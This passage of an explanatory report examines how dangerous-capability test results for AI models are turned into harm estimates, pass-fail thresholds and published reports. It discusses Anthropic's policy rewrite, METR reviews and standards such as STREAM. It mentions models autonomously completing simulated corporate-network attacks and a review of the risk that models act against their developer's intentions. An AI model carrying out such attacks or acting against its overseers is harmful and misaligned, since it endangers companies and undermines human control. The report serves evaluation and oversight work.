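Test results affect the estimates for only two of the ten kinds of attack, ransomware and data theft at large companies. For these, Anterola and colleagues used a 60% success rate because the model completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. That is a doubtful estimate of the success rate against real companies, because the simulated network had no active defenders. These two kinds of attack contribute $18 billion to the total, which would still have been $49.9 billion if the model had never completed the simulated attack.

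As in the fraud example, sampling error in the test adds less uncertainty than the other inputs do. The 95% interval for 6 successes in 10 is 26% to 88%, which would put the total between about $58 billion and $76 billion. The $500 billion starting point has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the total between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion.

The estimate also depends heavily on judgment. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, without a panel of experts or a simulation, and call them illustrative. They assume that limiting access to vetted users would cut the added loss about 200-fold, to $0.3 billion, but cite no data for this. They count additional attacks, but not any increase in the success rate of existing ones. If AI also raised the success rate of existing ransomware attacks on large companies from 50% to 60%, the estimate would rise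 by $20 billion. They also assume that AI does not help defenders. If better defenses prevented three quarters of the added harm from low-skill attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to estimate the expected harm at all.

### How far to trust the numbers

An insurer can check a flood model against decades of flood records, but there are no records of catastrophes caused by AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes this as a basic problem for the field. Several of the researchers who wrote it also helped build SaferAI's models, so the criticism comes from people who want the method to work.

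Data on ordinary crime are also incomplete. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), there is no complete public count of AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies. Even a good count of attacks would not show how many AI caused. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites about 1.1 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020, but AI is only one possible reason for the increase.

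Estimates for common crimes can be roughly checked against actual losses. Murray and colleagues point out that if an analyst predicts AI will increase losses tenfold and losses barely change, something in the calculation was wrong. For rare catastrophes, however, years without an attack would be compatible with many different estimates.

A detailed calculation can also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. A figure of $67.9 billion has three significant digits, although the starting point alone could be wrong by a factor of five. More detail does not necessarily help, because the inputs may be related to each other. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and Jackson and colleagues say that most current models treat inputs as independent. Some workshop participants doubted that the available data justified more complex models. It would be more honest to describe the estimate as "probably tens of billions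 of dollars" and publish the range.

When experts disagree by orders of magnitude, averaging their answers can hide the disagreement. If one expert expects a loss of $2 million a year and another expects $200 million, the average is $101 million, which neither believes. But the choice of whether to adopt a safeguard may not depend on who is right. A safeguard that halves the loss and costs $500,000 a year is worthwhile on either estimate. An equally effective one that costs $5 million a year is worthwhile only on the higher estimate, so decision-makers must either resolve the disagreement or decide under uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement about which protections work best can matter more than agreement about the total loss.

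The estimates can also go out of date quickly, because attackers and defenders respond to each other. Most current risk models describe one typical attack against a fixed defense. Analysts can model these responses, but that requires more inputs that nobody has measured. They can instead update a simple model often, although workshop participants worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

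Finally, an estimate covers only the attacks its authors thought of. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds. These estimates can help a developer decide which protections to add first, but a low total is weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

Google uses its harm estimates mainly to set priorities. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, it called its estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "highly uncertain" because data are lacking, but still used them to decide which scenarios to focus on most. For cyberattacks, it asked experts what each step of more than ten major past attacks had cost the attackers and how much AI might reduce that cost. It did not try to quantify the harm from automated AI research, which has no historical precedent.

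A pass-fail verdict has these problems too. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical fraud model releases it without safeguards because its 30% success rate is below the 50% threshold. The central estimate of the added loss then rises from $15 million to $75 million a year. The developer has either accepted that loss or assumed fewer attackers, smaller losses or stronger defenses, but the verdict doesn't show which. An explicit estimate may be just as wrong, but a critic can see that it assumes 100 criminal groups and argue that the real number is 1,000.

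### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on what a model can do from limits on the harm it may cause. A capability threshold might be a 50% success rate at invoice fraud. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a given amount of economic damage.

Regulators in other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

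Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as better in principle, because they limit what people actually care about. These thresholds also make it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing the results. However, risk estimates for AI are still unreliable, and a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the fraud example, lowering the central estimate from 100 criminal groups to 30 would cut every loss figure by 70%, and an outsider would find it hard to prove the new number wrong.

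They therefore recommend that companies set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. If risk estimates improve, companies can use them more directly in those decisions.

In the fraud example, suppose society will accept at most $50 million a year in added fraud losses. The mean loss is $114 million at a success rate of 30% and rises in proportion to that rate, so the limit corresponds to a success rate of about 13%. If the developer instead uses the median loss, which is $15 million at a 30% success rate, the model would reach the limit only if it succeeded every time. The capability threshold could therefore be about 13% or 100%, and a reader who sees only the threshold would not know whether it was based on the mean or the median. The mean is the right choice because the limit concerns expected harm.

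Anterola and colleagues also end up with a capability threshold. They propose additional safeguards for any model that can complete UK AISI's simulated corporate attack within a fixed budget, and say that this rule does not depend on their dollar estimates. To avoid reacting to noise, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But a single success in any number of attempts meets this requirement.

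Few companies have taken the first step that Koessler and colleagues recommend. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them.

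The review covers companies' written commitments, not their practices, and Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies. Stelling and colleagues add that a company without a stated limit still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, but that an implicit limit is hard for outsiders to examine.

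## When is a pass-fail threshold the right choice?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model and whether to add a particular safeguard. These are yes-or-no decisions, so even detailed test results eventually have to be reduced to a yes or no. A pass-fail threshold sets in advance which results lead to which decision. This works well if the threshold is in the right place and readers do not mistake a pass or fail for a measure of risk.

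### What a fixed line does well

It is much easier for an outsider to check whether a company followed a specific rule than whether it used good judgment. Anthropic's first safety policy, for example, required tests every three months and specified some of the methods. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found after a year. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one area did not establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic considered the resulting risk minimal. If the policy had only required "adequate testing", nobody could have said for certain that these were lapses.

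A threshold set in advance also makes a worrying result harder to dismiss. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) warns that staff facing a release deadline may call such a result a false alarm and then put their effort into justifying that decision. This is harder to do if the company has already promised to act on the result. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or if the company had put the required safeguards in place.

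A pass-fail threshold is the right choice when the question has a yes-or-no answer. For example, one verified success is enough to show that a model can break into a fully updated browser, as in OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra. If that is the question, the right rule is to count any success as a pass.

A developer can also be cautious without estimating harm, by setting the threshold well below the level of ability that worries it. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and the dangerous level. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. To choose a buffer, a developer still has to judge how quickly abilities will grow.

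Finally, a developer or tester can publish a verdict even when publishing the details would help attackers or competitors. For example, METR could share its main conclusions about the pace of research at Anthropic despite the company's redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

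### Where the line should sit

Suppose for simplicity that a model is either dangerous or safe, and that p is the probability that it is dangerous. Adding safeguards to a safe model is a false alarm, with cost F. Releasing a dangerous model without them is a miss, with cost M. On average, adding the safeguards costs (1 − p) × F in false alarms, and leaving them out costs p × M in misses. The developer should add them when

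p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

For example, safeguards might cost $10 million and prevent $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. A false alarm then wastes $10 million, while a miss costs a net $990 million, or 99 times as much. The developer should apply the safeguards once the probability of danger exceeds 1%.

To apply this rule to a test, the developer has to convert a score into a probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose that one in ten models of this kind is dangerous, that a dangerous model succeeds at the test task in 30% of runs, and that a safe one succeeds in 2%. After ten runs, the probability that the model is dangerous is 0.4% with no successes, 7% with one, 63% with two and 97% with three.

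| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act when the probability of danger exceeds | Successes in ten runs that should trigger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Two or more |
| 9 times as high | 10% | Two or more |
| 99 times as high | 1% | One or more |
| 999 times as high | 0.1% | Any result, even none |

In the last row, ten runs are too few to clear the model, because it would take 14 failures in a row to bring the probability of danger just below 0.1%.

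Following the most likely outcome means acting only when danger is more likely than not, which is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Few people would say they are when the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands. A 50% probability of danger also differs from a 50% success rate. In this example, even a developer who considers the two errors equally bad should act after two successes in ten.

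Lowering the threshold for safeguards from two successes to one reduces the share of dangerous models the developer misses from 15% to 3%, but increases the share of safe models that raise a false alarm from 2% to 18%. If missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the lower threshold is the better choice.

Setting the line requires only the ratio of the two costs. If everyone agrees that a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm, any line above 1% is too high, even if they disagree about the dollar amounts. They still need to estimate p, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the quality of the tests.

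Where to set a threshold also depends on the action it triggers. Suppose again that a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm. Extra monitoring that costs $1 million and prevents half of the harm is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.2%. A delay that costs $200 million and prevents all of the harm is worthwhile only if that chance is above 20%. If one threshold triggers both, the developer will start monitoring too late or delay too readily. Google's alert thresholds, which lead to further investigation, can reasonably be far below the levels at which it would withhold a model.

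### Triggering action and describing risk

If 100 models each have a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a 1% threshold is the right trigger for safeguards. All 100 models should get them, although about 98 of the alarms will be false. But reporting that "100 out of 100 models crossed the danger threshold" would greatly exaggerate the risk, since only about two are likely to be dangerous. With a 50% threshold, the count would be 0 out of 100, which is also misleading.

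A model can therefore cross a well-placed threshold while the risk is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for AI research.

The same case shows how a threshold can distort a description. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the figure in its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators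 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A strict rule may require different actions at 1.97 and 2.03, even though the risk is almost the same.

In November, a reader looking only for a verdict would have found two different ones a day apart. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, said that the model had not met the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

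### What a pass or a failure reveals

Failing an easy test is reassuring, but passing it is weak evidence of danger. Suppose again that one in ten models is dangerous. Dangerous models pass an easy test 99% of the time, and safe ones pass it 60% of the time. Dangerous models pass a hard test 30% of the time, and safe ones pass it 1% of the time.

| Test | Probability of danger after a failure | Probability of danger after a pass |
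|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3% | 15% |
| Hard | 7% | 77% |

If the two results are otherwise unrelated, a model that passes the easy test and fails the hard one has about an 11% chance of being dangerous, almost the same as the 10% chance before any testing.

Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" like this in biology when it announced a new version of its policy in February. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

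A threshold can trigger action even when test results are ambiguous. If missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, an 11% chance of danger is far more than enough to justify safeguards. Anthropic added stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 without proof that they were necessary. Ambiguity is a bigger problem when the response is very expensive, or when a company wants to persuade others to act too.

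Testers also need tests for abilities beyond the line, or they may not notice that a model has crossed it. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem. It ranks tests by the level of danger they can detect, from 0 to 10, and estimates an AI system's danger from the most severe test it passes. This estimate is a lower bound, because the system may be able to do more than any test has shown. If testing is equally thorough at every level, the chance of missing a crossing is

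e^(−r × d)

where r is the rate at which tests detect danger per level and d is how far the system has gone past the line.

In one scenario, the threshold is at level 5, the system has reached level 10, and the chance of tests missing the crossing is just under 10%. If testing is much sparser above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built harder tests, the chance rises to 40%. If the threshold is also above level 6, the chance exceeds 80%. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 would reduce the 40% to about 15%, assuming detection rates of 0.5 per level up to level 6 and 0.1 per level above it, which fit the published results.

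Bova and colleagues chose these numbers only for illustration. Their model also has no false alarms, so lowering the threshold appears to have no downside. The model supports setting the threshold low and building tests on both sides of it, but it cannot show how low the threshold should be.

### Why Anthropic moved away from pre-set thresholds

Changes to Anthropic's policy are relevant to many of these arguments. The first version, from September 2023, required certain safeguards at each level of ability, and the company committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying the tests in advance. It said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, staff had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold.

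The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from its models. The policy still contains capability thresholds, but Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one. It acknowledges that this flexibility has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

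One of Anthropic's reasons was that pre-set levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Two weeks before the rewrite, it said that ruling out one threshold for AI research required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but its own uncertainty made the case weak.

The other reasons concern the safeguards and pauses that the thresholds would have triggered. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for higher levels, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

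Under the cost-ratio rule, the $200 million delay described earlier was worthwhile above a 20% probability of danger because it would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model were dangerous. If competitors' models would cause 90% of that harm anyway, the delay would prevent only $100 million of harm and would not be worthwhile even if the model were certainly dangerous. The second argument is therefore valid, but it depends on an estimate of what competitors will do, and the company making the estimate would benefit from not having to pause.

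### The dispute over judgment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that declaring a model to be above one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down, at great cost and with little public benefit, so there was strong pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he expects staff to write more candidly about risk when their conclusions don't automatically trigger drastic consequences.

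If a fixed line can't move, commercial pressure may shift to how capabilities are measured, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and the consequences of crossing the line are severe. This is a serious objection to the claim that fixed lines resist such pressure.

Karnofsky also argues that rigid commitments can direct effort to the wrong place. He worries that the old policy's focus on preventing model theft led Anthropic to neglect more basic security work. He thinks public goals motivate a company best when they are ambitious but achievable. His example is the old policy's requirement to make models resistant to jailbreaks in biology and chemistry, which he says led Anthropic to build protections it would not have built otherwise. That success is also evidence for thresholds, at least where the required response is feasible.

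Critics of the change fear that a flexible policy leaves more room for motivated reasoning, a concern Karnofsky considers fair. According to GovAI, some also feel misled because Anthropic had let the pause commitment appear more binding than it was. An "escape clause" had always allowed the company to relax its safeguards in some circumstances if competitors lacked similar ones.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, at first viewed Anthropic's rewritten policy negatively but became more positive about it. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they had doubted that it would really pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Their main remaining concern is that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress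 and decides what to redact. They suggest that it could have made some commitments that would have placed little burden on it, such as requiring board approval before deploying a model above a certain capability level.

Outside review addresses part of this concern. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines another section of the August report, on the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions. According to the review, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The current policy requires outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model above the AI research threshold, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review. A review costs much less than a pause, so by the cost-ratio rule it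 should have a much lower threshold. Karnofsky agrees that the threshold for review should ideally be somewhat lower.

A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic redefined its AI research threshold in February, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. Under the July version, AI does not meet the threshold if it merely keeps progress steady while other factors slow it down, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says it is trying to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has been difficult to define. Anyone who suspects that the company was making the threshold harder to meet can compare the versions, because the threshold is written down and the changes are dated. Changes to a company's unwritten standards are much harder to see.

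Events since February partly support both sides. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" fits the critics' fear that a company will choose the more reassuring description. But Anthropic relied on expectations, rather than waiting for proof, when it declared in November that it had met the threshold. This is the kind of candor Karnofsky predicted, though outside scrutiny may have contributed, since METR had published its own findings five days earlier.

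Anthropic has also delayed models without relying on a pre-set threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described two delays. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers, the software that detects misuse. It also postponed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this second delay.

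These delays are evidence that a company can act on judgment at a commercial cost. But outsiders have no clear way to check whether Anthropic resumes too early. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, a judgment only Anthropic can make.

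Amodei also favors legislation that would block the training and deployment of new models until developers have matching safeguards, and suggests that a federal body could decide when a pause is needed. This resembles Anthropic's original if-then commitment, except that it would bind every developer, so a cautious company would not fall behind by complying. The federal body would still have to decide how to treat a model that passes the easy tests and fails the hard ones.

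## What should a report of these tests contain?

A company or regulator deciding what to do about a model with mixed results needs to know how often the model succeeded, in how many attempts and under what conditions. Testers usually have this information, even when they publish only a verdict or an average. The most useful addition to most reports would be a table of attempts and successes for each task.

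Readers can use these counts, which they cannot recover from a verdict, to calculate success rates, intervals, the chance of at least one success in several attempts, and the verdict under any threshold they choose. The table for the invented 40-task cybersecurity test would have 40 short rows, and a reader could use it to reproduce all the scores, from 25% to 60%, that the different rules gave.

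### Formats compared

| Format | Question it answers | Data it needs | Can testers supply it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate for each task, with number of runs | How often does the model succeed? | Successes and runs per task | Yes, at almost no cost, but many reports give only averages |
| Confidence interval | How far off could the rate be? | The same counts | Yes, and readers can calculate it if they have the counts |
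| Success against attempts or budget | What could an attacker achieve with more tries or money? | Repeated runs and a log of tokens used | Partly: UK AISI publishes budget curves, while developers often give one or two points |
| Every run shown separately | Is the average typical, and how good is the best run? | The score of each run | Yes, cheaply |
| Partial progress | How far do failed attempts get? | Tasks divided into steps | Yes for simulated networks, but other tests may need redesigning |
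| Probability that the rate exceeds a threshold | How likely is it that the model is over the line? | Counts and a starting assumption | Yes, with a short calculation |
| Scenarios weighted by severity | How much harm is likely? | Numbers of attackers, effects of safeguards, losses | Not reliably, though rough ranges exist for some cybercrime |
| Verdict with its decision rule | What will the developer do, and what result would have changed that? | A rule written before the test | Yes, but developers tend to publish only part of the rule |

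Some government reports already include confidence intervals. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has a chart of how often Kimi K3 and other models turned a given software flaw into a working attack, with a 95% confidence interval for each success rate.

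Averages can hide the most important runs. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated corporate network, and completed the attack three times. Ten attempts that all stopped at step 22 would have the same average but no completed attack. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases. They argue that a single dangerous answer can have serious consequences, and that the best run may be an early sign of what a model could do with better tools.

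A maximum score is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because it tends to rise as testers do more runs. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a model has a mean score of 47.3% and a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 5 runs would average about 57%, and the best of 50 about 66%.

If a developer also publishes its decision rule, outsiders can check whether it followed the rule. For example, a developer might promise to add safeguards if there is more than a 10% probability that a model's success rate on a test exceeds 25%. If all success rates are assumed equally likely before testing, one success in ten runs puts that probability at 20%, which triggers the safeguards, while no successes puts it at 4%, which is too low to trigger them. OpenAI publishes a threshold for each of its biological tests but not how many a model must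 cross to be rated High, so outsiders can check only part of its reasoning.

Severity is the hardest thing to add, but testers could start with broad categories. Security researchers already rate software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Irregular could use it to divide the 86 challenges that GPT-6 Astra solved into severity bands without describing any of the flaws. The bands would separate a minor flaw in a phone app from one that gives an attacker control of a server. They would not measure expected harm, which also depends on how many people use the software and how quickly they update it.

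### Grading tasks that a model rarely solves

A success rate gives little information about a task that a model never completes. One model may fail because of a single difficult step, while another needs help throughout, and both score 0 out of 10. In their 2024 study of early Gemini models, Phuong and colleagues addressed this problem by measuring how much help a model needed.

At each step, the model proposed several actions and a human expert chose the best one. Choosing one of N options provides at most log₂ N bits of information, so a choice among four options counts as 2 bits. The task's score is the total over all steps. If a model needs an expert to choose among four options at ten steps, it requires 20 bits of help, while a later version that needs this at only three steps requires 6. Both versions might have a success rate of zero without help, but the later one is much closer to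 completing the task.

In 2024, Højmark and colleagues tested a way of converting bits into a success rate and found that it underestimated the real success rate on every task they tried. The conversion assumes that the model would otherwise choose at random and that only the expert's choice would work, so the chance of success without help would be 1 in 64 for 6 bits and about one in a million for 20 bits. One reason it gives too low a figure is that several options may work. If two of the four options would work at each of the ten steps, a model choosing at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, about a thousand times higher than the conversion gives.

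Testers should therefore report the bits as a measure of help, without converting them. This measure is particularly relevant to an attacker who knows enough to guide the model, a case that fully automated tests leave out. But an expert has to follow every run, a less skilled expert may make the model look worse, and choosing among options doesn't help if none of them would work. The measure is better suited to a few important tasks than to a whole test.

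### A model entry for one test

The table shows how a report could present Mythos Preview's original result on The Last Ones.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | A simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours |
| Success rate | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts (30%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 7% to 65%, for further attempts on this network under the same conditions |
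| Chance of at least one complete attack | About 53% in two attempts and 71% in three |
| Budget | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt; the model was still making progress at the limit |
| Steps reached | All 32 in three attempts, about 18 on average in the other seven, and 22 on average overall |
| Test conditions | The model worked without human help and began with access to the network |
| Differences from real targets | No active defenders, few defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alarms |
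| What not to infer | The success rate against a well-defended company; the limit of the model's ability with a larger budget; how much it would help a skilled attacker; how many attacks will happen or what they will cost |

UK AISI published nearly all of this information. The interval and the chances of success in two or three attempts follow from the 3 successes in 10, so the entry requires no new testing.

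The entry would be more useful if it also gave the step where each failed attempt stopped. If all seven stopped at the same step, an attacker who could do that step unaided might succeed almost every time. If they stopped at seven different steps, the attacker would need a wider range of skills.

The last row of the table would discourage readers from treating the 30% as a success rate against large companies, as Anterola and colleagues did with a later version's result on this network.

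### What standards and laws require

STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, comes closest to requiring an entry like this. To meet it fully, a report must state which scores would indicate that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the testers chose those scores before or after the test. It must also give the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, the limits on time or tokens, and the safeguards that were active. All of this must be in one document, so that readers don't have to look for details in the paper that introduced the test.

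The standard covers only reporting quality, so a badly designed test can meet every criterion if the report describes it fully. The first version applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, not to expert red teaming or human uplift trials. It also lets testers choose which summary statistics to report, so they can comply without giving a success rate for each task.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM to score the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Two of the three researchers helped design STREAM, and the third also worked on it. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, but no report came close to meeting 16 for a single test. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly,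 and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used the same virology test. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. OpenAI used an easier version of the test, in which only one answer to each question was correct, and o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later used the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier version had not shown.

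None of the three reports stated concretely what results would have led to a different conclusion about the model's abilities. OpenAI has since improved on this by publishing its indicative thresholds for GPT-6 Astra. The study is too small and too old to describe current reports in general, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

A much larger review, *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that missing details are still common. It collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, most of which do not concern dangerous capabilities. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test. 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organization. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the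 review's 5% threshold about half the time. The 96.5% figure may be somewhat too high, because some settings may be available in documents that the review's database did not capture.

Government guidance is less specific about dangerous capabilities. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a voluntary guide that covers analyzing and reporting results. The guide still appears to be a draft, since NIST's list of announcements included no final version in early December. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) says the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against broad claims.

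NIST's draft guide also suggests that testers consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals. In its comment, Princeton University asked NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, as well as the variation between runs. With those additions, the guide would cover most of what a count of pass-fail verdicts leaves out.

AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft on measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The draft is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

 

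*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union, explains how to choose and run tests. It does not cover uplift trials, most issues specific to agent tasks, or the interpretation of results, which includes how to reach a verdict from a score.

The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which the White House said it had finalized on August 3. At the time, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document or the measures testers would use.

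The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires much more detail. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. Before releasing a model that could pose large-scale risks, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report with all relevant test results and an explanation of how it ran and scored the tests. The signatory must also state the conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. The three company reports from 2025 lacked a similar statement.

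Signatories of the Code must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples help the AI Office check the grading, but five are too few to reliably reveal rare successes. If a model succeeds in 2% of runs, there is about a 90% chance that five random runs include no success. The Code partly addresses this by also requiring any other records that materially affect how the risk is understood.

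Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the Code lets them use a label such as "moderate" or a risk matrix instead of numbers. The public may see much less than the AI Office does, because signatories have to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators when they release a new frontier model. They must also publish a policy that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not require developers to report success rates, numbers of runs or uncertainty intervals. A developer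 could probably comply by reporting that a model crossed none of four thresholds.

### The costs of publishing more

Some details could help attackers. For example, a list of biological tasks with a success rate for each might show which parts of the work a model does well. Testers can reduce this risk by replacing the task names with numbers or broad categories, which leaves the statistics intact. If details are too sensitive to publish, such as methods of getting around safeguards, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer share them with an independent body, like a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Readers then have to trust that body, but this is better than relying on the developer alone.

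Repeating tests costs money, but often little relative to the stakes of the decision. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so adding another 30 runs to an initial 10 would cost about $2,550. If the success rate stayed at 30%, the 95% interval would narrow from 7%–65% to 17%–47%. Exercises that need constant expert supervision are much harder to repeat, but testers can at least report how many attempts they made, including those they abandoned.

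Small testing organizations may not be able to afford even the cheaper runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to balance the number of tasks and runs against their budget, and considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of tests are good practice. Reporting an interval helps because readers can then see how certain the results are on a smaller budget.

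Many readers need a one-line summary, which can state what was measured instead of giving a verdict. A report could give the result on The Last Ones as "3 complete attacks in 10 attempts on a simulated network without active defenders (95% interval: 7% to 65%)". This is only slightly longer than "first model to complete the simulated attack" and much harder to misread. Reuel and colleagues have built a system that presents the same results differently to researchers and policy readers, and lets both trace a summary score back to the test and measure behind it.

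Published test questions can end up in a model's training data and make later scores too high. Testers can avoid most of this problem by publishing the results and one example question while keeping the other questions private. Reed and colleagues consider the risk from a single example much lower than the risk from publishing the whole test.

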